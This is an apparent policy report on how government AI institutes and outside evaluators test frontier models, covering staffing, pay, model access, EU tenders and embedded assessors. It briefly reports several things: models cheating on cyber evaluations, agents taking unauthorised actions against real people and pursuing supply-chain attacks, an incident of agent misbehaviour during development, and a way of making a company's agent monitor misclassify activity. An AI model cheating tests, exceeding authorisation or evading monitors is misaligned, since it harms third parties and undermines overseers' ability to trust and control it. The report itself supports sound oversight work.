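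OPM's rule limits authority over people. A specialist on an IPA assignment could still design an evaluation, lead the team that runs it and write the conclusion. At NSF, rotators made decisions about grants worth far more than their salaries. An AI testing institute could likewise put the visitor in charge of the technical project and a permanent official in charge of the staff. The permanent official should also sign decisions on findings that affect a developer's legal duties, because the visitor may have left by the time the developer challenges them. This works only if the official understands the evidence well enough to question it, so the institute needs permanent technical staff even with a good supply of visitors.

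## Evaluation teams inside government

An oversight body with enough permanent technical staff can test new models itself, so it can choose what to test and doesn't have to wait for a developer or university to publish results. Testing each new generation of models also keeps its staff current. But a team like this takes time to build, and it can test only the models it can access.

### From a new model to a finding

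Under an access agreement, the developer lets the team use the model, often before release, and may switch off the model's safeguards so that refusals don't hide what it can do. The team then picks tests that fit the risk in question, or builds harder ones if current models already pass the old ones. It runs each test several times because the model may succeed once and fail the next time. Staff study the record of each attempt to see how the model succeeded or why it failed, and colleagues check their conclusions. The team then tells the developer about any weaknesses and reports to officials.

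These stages take very different amounts of time. In November 2026, UK AISI tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The times in this table come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

| Stage | When | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Designing, building and securing the network | Before the test | 5 months |
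| Running the test | 10–13 November | 4 days |
| Analysis, review and publication | 13 November to 1 December | 18 days |

The median run took 15.4 hours and cost about $168 in model usage, so the twelve runs cost roughly $2,000 in total. Since cheaper computing would save very little, a government that wants faster judgments should spend money on the people who build tests and interpret results.

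Building a test in advance doesn't add to the lag if the test is ready when the model arrives, but the 18 days at the end do. OpenAI published its own account of the model's risks on 17 November, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), and the public waited another two weeks for the government's results. Officials and OpenAI may have seen those results earlier.

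A team can also make the mistake of saving time by stopping a model too soon. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens (small pieces of text) that a model may read and write in one attempt. In mid-2026, UK AISI reported that raising these caps changed both the ability it measured and how fast frontier models appeared to improve. It has since released a tool that keeps a test running until the estimate is stable.

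Analysis takes time because a success isn't always genuine. In July, the institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so its staff have to check how a model reached the goal as well as count how often it did.

The tests can also do harm. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents that the institute was testing took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October the institute published an inquiry into why one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software it relies on. The institute also described new security measures and said that some work remained. Its staff ran the Zero Energy tests with internet access switched off. Such precautions take time away from testing, but a government body that studies dangerous abilities can hardly skip them.

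### Staff, pay and budgets

The British, European and American teams differ in size, in how they employ people and in what they produce.

| | UK AISI | EU AI Office | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff, plus others | Over 140, including over 40 in the safety unit | No headcount available |
| Pay | £65,000–£145,000 for most technical offers | About $55,000–$120,000 in 2025, lightly taxed | No range available |
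| Contracts | Direct employment, fixed terms and secondments | New contract staff get one year, extendable to six in total | Federal employment, with plans for guest researchers |
| Budget | £66m a year | €46.5m, by an outside estimate from 2025 | $10m a year |
| Main output | Model tests, research and testing software | Supervision of developers and evaluation methods | Assessments of Chinese models, and guidance |

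Published headcounts for the British institute cover different groups of staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from autumn 2025, reports around 250 people that August, about 90 of them technical. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives roughly 100 employees, which is probably the technical staff alone. The technical team had just over 30 people in May 2024, so it roughly tripled in fifteen months and then grew more slowly.

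The AI Office has missed its hiring target. In autumn 2025 it had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. In June 2026, Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that it had more than 140 (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). It had grown by about 15 people, less than half the number planned. Virkkunen added that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

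The AI Office expects to fill about 40 posts during 2027 if the EU's budget allows. According to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), these will go to technology specialists, lawyers, operations specialists and paralegals, mostly in two units. Well under 40 of the new staff will therefore be evaluators. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the office's compliance and safety units needed at least 200 people between them.

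CAISI's budget is $10 million, about an eighth of what its British counterpart, UK AISI, has, as ABC News noted. If CAISI paid everyone UK AISI's top technical salary, worth about $195,000, and bought nothing else, its budget would cover 51 people.

No government team can match the pay at AI companies, where technical staff can easily earn seven-figure packages. UK AISI narrows the gap with a technical allowance, which lets it pay more without rewriting the pay scale for other civil servants. AISI's *Expression of Interest* for its red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, lists a top salary of £145,000, made up of a £74,605 base and a £70,395 allowance.

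EU pay scales leave less room for this, and András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that this rigidity made it hard to attract people from the private sector. Pay can't fully explain the AI Office's slower growth, however. The office must hire EU citizens, while the British institute can take people of almost any nationality, and the EU's selection process takes months. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said some candidates had accepted other jobs while they waited. Comparing the two shows that a government can assemble a large technical team while paying far less than the companies, but not how much each of these differences matters, because they all favour the UK.

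The AI Office's latest recruitment call shows why hiring takes so long. Candidates had to respond by 8 September 2026 for jobs that will open during 2027, and they must also register in a separate EU database. When a post becomes vacant, the Commission searches the responses for good matches and may then invite those candidates to a multiple-choice test and an interview. Someone who applied on the last day could wait four to sixteen months to start.

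**Contracts.** The Commission classifies the new recruits as "contract staff for auxiliary tasks", though their duties include evaluating models and investigating breaches of the law. A first contract lasts one year. If recruits need the same six months to learn the job as rotating fellows, they are fully productive for half of that year, compared with 92% of a six-year stay. The office therefore benefits greatly from renewing contracts. When staff reach the six-year limit, it will mainly lose their knowledge of old cases and of how each company behaves.

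**Turnover.** None of the three bodies publishes a turnover rate or an average length of service, so outsiders can't compare how long they keep their specialists. The available reports are anecdotal. At least two people left the AI Office for UK AISI in 2025, though Friederike Grosse-Holz had earlier moved the other way. ABC News reported departures from CAISI without saying how many. Some UK AISI staff described their jobs to The New York Times as a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave. The three bodies could easily publish an annual departure rate for technical staff, which would be a better guide to their prospects than total headcount.

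### The output of the American centre

ABC News reported in November that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had begun asking about this in August. NIST's own list of the centre's work shows that it still publishes guidance, but the list includes no model newer than GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that Z.ai released on 14 August. The items added after the GLM-5.3 entry are guidance, including a draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task, which is open for comment until February 2027.

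All four models on the list from 2026 are Chinese: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. In late 2024, the American and British institutes had jointly published pre-release tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The centre may still test American models in private, but outsiders can't learn from its recent public work how it judges the models that most Americans use.

### Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

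Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it from general release because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. UK AISI published its test results six days later. No other government body outside the United States had been able to test the model, according to The New York Times.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of them. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network, which it did in three of ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model failed to complete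 Cooling Tower, a simulation focused on systems that control physical equipment.

UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack weakly defended systems on its own, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. In the test, its staff had told the model to attack and had given it access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

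The other bodies were in very different positions that month:

| Body | People able to test it | Access to the model | Test published in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | About 100 technical staff | Yes | Yes, on 13 April |
| EU AI Office | Technical staff in its safety unit | A briefing from Anthropic | None |
| EU Scientific Panel | No members until 1 June | None | None |
| US centre (then CAISI) | Technical staff, but a change of director | Probably | None on NIST's list |

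The gap between the UK and the EU had more to do with access than with staffing. The AI Office had specialists, many with a background in cybersecurity, but Anthropic had only briefed the Commission on the model's cyber abilities and risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. Even a larger team would have needed access to the model to test it. By June Anthropic had offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports the Commission. It is unknown whether the AI Office could have matched the British tests with the same access.

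The EU panel's absence mattered less than it seems. Its members took office 55 days after the announcement. If they had already been in office, they could have prepared a qualified alert, but they had no laboratory and would still have needed evidence from someone else. The best evidence available came from London.

Lack of access is a poor explanation for why the American centre published no assessment of Mythos Preview. If the British institute was the only non-American government body with the model, an American one probably had it too. The centre also evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro that same month, so its staff could still finish an assessment during the change of director. They may have tested Mythos Preview for officials only, or someone may have decided against publishing, which more staff would not have changed.

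The six days are a poor measure of how fast the British team works. UK AISI later described the work as pre-deployment testing, so its staff had probably started before the announcement. Their simulated networks, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, were also ready, because the staff had already tried seven other models on both. The team's speed depended on having these tests and an agreement in place before anyone outside Anthropic had heard of the model.

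### How long a test stays hard

UK AISI has repeatedly replaced its cyber tests since 2023. It began by asking chatbots questions, moved on to capture-the-flag challenges and then built simulated networks. In its April report on Mythos Preview, it warned that networks without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models.

About a month later, on 13 May, the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed both networks. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence of progress by itself, since two equally able models would differ by at least that much about a third of the time. The first completion of Cooling Tower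 is better evidence.

The Zero Energy network was meant to last. It follows many standard defensive practices, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on cyber security, reviewed its design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike the earlier networks, Zero Energy contained no weak route for a model to find, so a model had to discover its own way in.

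GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, and the earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time, though the institute said more time or different instructions might have helped it. Both Astra models did original security research during the runs, which the institute had not seen before in its simulated networks. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that his team had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

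Several conditions limit what the result means:

- OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the result doesn't describe the public version. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute's technical report, makes this point in its abstract.
- The network had automatic security controls, but no staff who might notice an intruder and respond.
- A set-up mistake gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold.
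- The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users.

In April the institute had said it would build networks with active monitoring and real-time responses to an attack. Zero Energy had stronger defences, but no defenders to monitor the network or respond to attacks. The next version will test attacks that start outside the network separately from those that start with a foothold inside it, which should show how much the mistake mattered. Thesis9 also reports that the institute regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" for what these models can do.

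Twelve successes out of twelve also leave little room to measure further progress. A model with a 78% success rate would still succeed twelve times in a row about 5% of the time, so the test can't reliably separate a very good model from a near-perfect one. Time and cost are still useful for comparing models. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, nearly three times as long and two and a half times as much as its successor's.

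Test builders have to aim at models that don't exist yet, and they can estimate how far ahead to aim. UK AISI tracks the length of cyber task, in human working time, that models complete with 80% reliability. If this length doubles every d months, a test takes b months to build and the team wants it to stay hard for another m months, then:

required difficulty ÷ what today's models can do = 2^((b + m) ÷ d)

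In November 2025 the institute estimated the doubling time at 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Suppose a team takes five months to build a test and wants it to last a year. Using the older estimate, it would make the test about 4.4 times as demanding as what today's models can manage. Using the newer one, it would make the test about 12 times as demanding. If the team used the older estimate but the newer one was right, the test would last five months instead of twelve. If the true doubling time were about 2.4 months, models would be able to pass the test by the time it was ready.

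The formula is only a guide, because the doubling times come from narrower tasks than taking over a network, and nobody has said that UK AISI designed Zero Energy this way. But it does show why a modest forecasting error can waste months of work. The institute has repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards this year, so it would be wise to start on each new test before the last one stops separating models, and to add difficulty in stages. A network with several levels of defence would still separate models after they had passed the easiest level.

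### Access by goodwill and by law

UK AISI has no regulatory power, so a developer that dislikes its findings can stop cooperating. This could make the institute reluctant to publish bad news. Its recent record is somewhat reassuring. On 28 September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Six weeks later, OpenAI let it test GPT-6.2 Astra before release. One example can't show how a company would respond to a finding that threatened its revenue, but the institute has also kept its access despite finding major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

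The AI Security Institute says it has "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but The New York Times reported that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. Both could be true if the companies discuss their safety methods but withhold their training data and techniques. An evaluator who can only test the finished model may discover that it behaves badly but be unable to find out why.

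The EU has the opposite problem. Virkkunen told Parliament that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August 2026. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain argued, in an article that the Future of Life Institute summarised, that the EU should combine its legal powers with technical expertise like Britain's. Farrell says the AI Office has a legal basis to seek oversight of Mythos Preview if Anthropic plans to deploy it in the EU. A developer that doesn't deploy its strongest model there might therefore have more room to refuse oversight, although the risk to European networks would remain.

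Getting access to a model through a legal demand may also be slower than getting it voluntarily, because the company can question the demand's scope. A company that volunteers a model can hand it over weeks before release. The AI Office would do best to normally rely on voluntary testing and keep its legal power for companies that refuse. The threat of compulsion would make voluntary offers more reliable than they are in Britain.

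### What the teams leave untested

All three teams put much of their effort into cyber security. The subject deserves the attention, and results are easy to judge because a model either takes over the simulated network or doesn't. Manipulation takes longer to test, because evaluators usually have to recruit volunteers and measure how their beliefs change. If a team reports only what it can test quickly, officials may wrongly assume that risks missing from its reports don't exist.

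UK AISI's work extends beyond its best-known results. In 2026 it also studied whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked, whether models would sabotage safety research, and whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from a published description. It has covered developers less evenly. Of the leading models in November, it tested only OpenAI's on Zero Energy, even though Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on the Epoch index. It expects to test other companies' models, but until it does, nobody can say whether the Astra models are unusually good at this kind of attack.

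The AI Office has to cover more risks with fewer evaluators. Its call for technology specialists lists knowledge of cyber attacks, of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, of manipulation and of loss of control, as well as risks to public health and fundamental rights. Forty people can't run original tests on all of these for every model generation. They will have to rely on developers' tests for some subjects and decide which of those tests to repeat themselves.

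### Who acts on the findings

In Britain, test findings reach decision-makers quickly. After the Mythos tests, the government wrote to business leaders. The day after UK AISI published the Zero Energy results, Constantin reported that the NCSC was telling organisations to reassess their resilience. In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh wrote that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The NCSC had helped to shape the test, so its staff already understood what a success would mean. Before testing starts, other institutes could likewise involve the officials who will use the results.

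British officials can warn companies about a model, but they can't use the institute's findings to order the developer to change it. After the November tests, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on high-risk cyber help. The company may have planned the tighter safeguards anyway, since it had already placed the model in its own highest category of cyber risk.

The institute also shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. Secrecy is reasonable when a report would help an attacker, but it means Parliament and the public can't check whether ministers acted on a warning. The institute could publish the date and subject of each private report without revealing its contents, and a committee with security clearance could then ask what ministers did in response.

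In Washington, the centre has found it harder to reach decision-makers, as its small part in the export controls on Anthropic's models showed. One promising channel is its agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing. Under the agreement, the centre supports the evaluation of AI systems during procurement. A purchasing officer has to decide by a certain date whether to buy, so the centre has a clear time to give its advice.

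On paper, the AI Office has the most direct way to turn test results into evidence, because its technology specialists work in case teams with the lawyers who investigate breaches of the AI Act. But that evidence must withstand a challenge from a company facing a fine. An evaluator in London can publish a preliminary result with caveats, while one in Brussels may need to repeat the test, document every setting and let the company reply, and the developer may have replaced the model before the case is ready.

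## Outside evaluators and the AI companies

No government team is large enough to test every new model for every risk, so oversight bodies also rely on people they don't employ. Outside evaluators are organisations, other than the developer and the oversight body, that test models or build tests. A government can buy tests from them, read the findings of those that companies choose to give access, or require companies to hire auditors. It can also accept companies' own test results.

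| Kind of reliance | Who pays | Who has access | Who may publish | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors, as in the EU tender | The government | The contractor, to public models and whatever the government obtains | The government controls its private tests | The government, within the contract |
| Evaluators whom a company admits | Often the evaluator's donors; the company supplies desks and computing | Evaluators, within limits the company agrees to | The evaluator, after the company's redactions | The company or the evaluator |
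| Auditors whom a company must hire | The company | The auditor, as far as the audit requires | Depends on the law and the contract | The company can change auditors but not skip the audit |
| The company's own results | The company | The company's staff | The company | The company, unless a law requires a report |

A company that can withdraw an evaluator's access has some influence over the evaluator, even if it pays nothing. A government that buys tests avoids this problem, but buying them doesn't get it into a company's offices.

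### The EU's €9 million tender

In April 2025 the EU AI Office announced that it would hire contractors to help it judge the risks of general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the tender at €9,080,000, split into six lots that organisations can bid for separately. The post *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M here* gives the budgets of four lots, which leaves about €2.3 million for the other two.

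| Lot | Subject | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8m |
| 2 | Cyber attacks | €2m |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.8m |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2m |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | About €2.3m together with lot 6 |
| 6 | Software and methods for testing AI agents | See lot 5 |

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, sets similar tasks for the first five lots. Contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could cause harm and what level of ability should cause concern. They then build new tests that only the Commission may use, fit existing public tests into the same framework, and write a standard procedure for assessing the results. The office can also order more complex work, such as uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI model's help.

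Bids for the EU AI Office's safety-monitoring tender were due by 25 August 2025, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025), and the Commission chose contractors late that year. FAR.AI, which leads the consortium that won lot 1, will deliver threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. Its partners are SecureBio, SaferAI, GovAI, Nemesys Insights and EquiStamp. SecureBio (2026) announced its role on 3 February. METR and Epoch AI are also among the AI Office's contractors.

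Six organisations share the €1.8 million for lot 1, an average of €300,000 each, which would pay two of UK AISI's best-paid testers for less than a year. The money is enough to build some good tests, but not to rebuild them for every model generation.

The best score on the Epoch index rose by 24 points between the bid deadline and November 2026, so a test that looked hard in a bid may be too easy by the time the contractor delivers it.

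The notice gives no contract lengths, and its list of tasks doesn't include replacing a test once the leading models pass it. Two provisions partly address this. Contractors must brief the AI Office regularly on new models, incidents and testing techniques, so officials should at least hear when a test is outdated. They can then order new work on demand, if the budget allows. Otherwise they would need another tender. The first took roughly eight months from announcement to award, and at the current rate the best score would rise about 9 points in that time.

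The Commission could avoid much of this by paying for a level of difficulty instead of a particular test. A contract might require the supplier to replace any test that the best model passes nine times out of ten. Bidders would charge more, because they would bear the cost of unexpectedly fast progress. But they follow the field closely, so they can plan for such progress better than a procurement officer.

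### Evaluators inside the companies

Contractors who test a finished model can miss what happened while the company was building it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI's agents misbehaved much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how the company monitors and restricts its models. An embedded assessor, who works for an outside evaluator but has continuing access inside the AI company, can examine these controls directly.

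The first trial took place in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat the system that monitors its AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing a single software setting made the system misidentify an agent's activity, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

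A second visit showed the limits of short access. METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident but stayed six. They could not query the model involved. They also had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

In September the chief executives of both companies promised to give evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started work with this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and the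 consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. In principles it released in September, OpenAI had asked for time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

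The terms differ considerably:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | Number not announced; OpenAI approves each person |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Risk assessments | Whether models try to subvert efforts to align or control them | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
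| Access | Like an employee's | Limited to an agreed scope | A handful of models, selected tests and past records |
| Limits on publishing | Narrow redactions | Redactions and requested delays | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's terms. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce's staff can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also treats the right to explain limits on access publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

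Critics say OpenAI has offered less than it promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

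The critics have the better case on the broken promise. Transluce itself writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026) reaches the same view in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, though he welcomes the pilots and the choice of evaluators. A narrow pilot can still be useful. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests for deception are weak, officials will know to trust those tests less, even though Transluce didn't attend staff meetings.

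### What reaches the oversight body

An embedded assessor may learn much that officials never do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November, so its evidence was only weeks old. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it might help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

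An official who reads that report gets a current conclusion but can't check much of the reasoning behind it. Anthropic's concern is reasonable, since publishing a way to speed up AI research could increase the risk that METR was measuring. The EU AI Office could demand the missing evidence from Anthropic and keep it confidential, but the American centre has no power to demand documents.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, had a much longer lag. It covered models as they stood on 15 July, 113 days earlier. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them had been low, and thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An overseer would have wanted to know this in July. By November, the best score on the Epoch index had risen by at least 4 points at the usual rate, and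 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 four days after the review.

Under its terms, Transluce will give its full report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the terms don't provide for a government to receive it. The public version can't include results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those are often the newest models, so the public findings will tend to be least complete where officials most need up-to-date information.

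Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter, with serious unresolved concerns going to the company's board and eventually to a government body. If each quarterly report came out a month after its evidence cutoff, the evidence would be two and a half months old on average when people read it. They also discuss exit clauses, which would let a developer block publication of the findings but not hide that an assessment took place. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also let the company suppress the findings that officials most need.

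The American centre signed more voluntary testing agreements with developers in May 2026. It has not recently published any tests of American models, so these agreements keep only officials informed, at best.

### Accepting the company's own results

A developer's staff can test a model months before outsiders see it, so their results come soonest, but they are also the hardest to trust. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research because it couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the model had already done too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to settle the question. Anthropic's conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

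People who work with a model every day are well placed to judge what it can do, and their knowledge is current. But sixteen employees is a small sample. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random and all sixteen had given the same answer, up to 17% of its staff could disagree without making that result surprising at the usual 5% level. The employees also work for a company that would face stricter duties under its own policy if they answered differently.

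Outside tests before release correct some of this. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. Outside teams tested GPT-5 in areas such as long-running autonomous work, deception, cyber attacks and planning laboratory experiments. OpenAI arranged these tests, but the teams used their own methods.

Laws can make companies report sooner without making the reports more independent. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The state gets fairly recent information, but only as summarized by the company, so these reports are best used to decide what someone other than the company should test.

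### Auditors whom companies must hire

Governments have begun to require outside checks rather than rely on companies to invite them. Signatories of the EU code of practice must have qualified independent evaluators test their models, with some exceptions, including one for companies that search for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. That exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it may leave some models without independent testing when many companies release them at once.

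Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large frontier developers, from 2028, to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with the part of the law that requires a published safety framework. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company followed its framework without judging whether the framework was good. The governor signed the law in July 2026, at least 17 months before audits begin. If the current trend continues, the best score on the Epoch index will rise about 20 points in that time.

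An annual audit is a slow way to learn about a model. It can work well for subjects that change slowly, such as whether the company keeps proper records or has a working channel for employees' complaints. Assessing the newest model's abilities can be left to people who test it when it arrives.

The federal timetable is faster but rests on voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, one of the main things to be audited, aren't due until a month later, on 31 January 2027.

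It isn't clear that auditors know how to check the most serious risks. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature because no settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may have only taught the models to do well on those tests. Without an accepted standard like the ones accountants use, AI auditors may have to rely on their own judgment. Cotra wants the evidence published so that other researchers can argue about it.

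A company that pays for its own audit can choose an auditor who is likely to be lenient. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has published a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) points out that the standard's check on employment misses recent jobs at the company, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard can't stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of being invited back.

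Evaluators can depend on an AI company even when it doesn't pay them. METR says it relies on donations, not fees, but it needs a company's permission to assess that company from the inside. An oversight body could reduce the pressure on auditors to please companies by choosing the auditor itself and billing the company, so that the auditor would not lose its next job over an unwelcome report.

### Knowing enough to judge the work

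A government that buys all its expertise may lack the ability to tell good work from bad. The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal named this ability in their 1990 paper *Absorptive Capacity*. A firm's absorptive capacity is its ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it. It depends largely on what the firm already knows, and firms build it partly by doing their own research.

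Cohen and Levinthal also warned that in a fast-moving field, a firm that stops investing in its own knowledge may later fail to notice important developments, and so see no reason to start investing again. They studied companies, which lose money when they misjudge a technology. The danger is probably greater for a regulator, which may get no such signal until an accident occurs.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how this can happen in government. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers check designs on its behalf, while the manufacturers still pay them. The 737 MAX had a flight-control program called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down without a pilot's command. FAA specialists knew about an early version that worked only at high speed. Boeing later extended it to low speeds and gave it much more control over the tail, but key FAA officials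 did not fully understand the change. Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about the MCAS software to assess Boeing's work on it independently. The FAA's technical judgment was out of date because Boeing had changed the software after officials looked at it. A 2020 report by the House transportation committee cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees who assessed Boeing's work for the FAA said they had experienced undue pressure.

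Regulators can still delegate some of their work. The FAA had delegated work to manufacturers for decades while flying became far safer, and it could hardly have hired enough engineers to do everything itself. Congress kept the system in its reforms of December 2020 but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who take part. Embedded assessors are more independent than Boeing's engineers were, because the AI developer doesn't employ them. The work of Boeing's engineers is more like an AI company's own test results.

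For AI, the most useful lesson is about changes a developer makes after an assessment, such as giving a model new tools or monitoring agents differently. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on a list of changes that the developer must report. The developer would still decide whether a listed change had occurred, so someone outside the company needs enough access to notice unreported ones.

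An oversight body can also check its suppliers by repeating some of their work. Suppose a contractor delivers a large set of results and 5% of them are wrong. If the body's staff repeat n results chosen at random:

chance of finding at least one error = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

Repeating 20 gives a 64% chance, and repeating 45 gives about 90%. This is much less work than running the whole set, but it takes people who can run the tests properly, which is one reason in-house teams remain necessary. It also works only if the tests are repeatable. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, similarly said in October that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes, citing TechCrunch.

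### One small pool of experts

The same few organisations take part in many of these arrangements. METR works inside Anthropic and OpenAI, assists the EU AI Office and is a partner of UK AISI. SecureBio builds biological tests for the EU, has a contract with the American centre and evaluates models for Anthropic. GovAI belongs to the EU's lot 1 consortium, and five of the eight people who wrote *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* work there.

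These overlaps have benefits. An evaluator who learns at one company how agents evade monitoring will know what to look for at the next, and a government that hires the evaluator gains that experience. SecureBio can build on its earlier work with each new client. Because so few people are qualified, a rule against serving more than one client would leave some clients without an evaluator.

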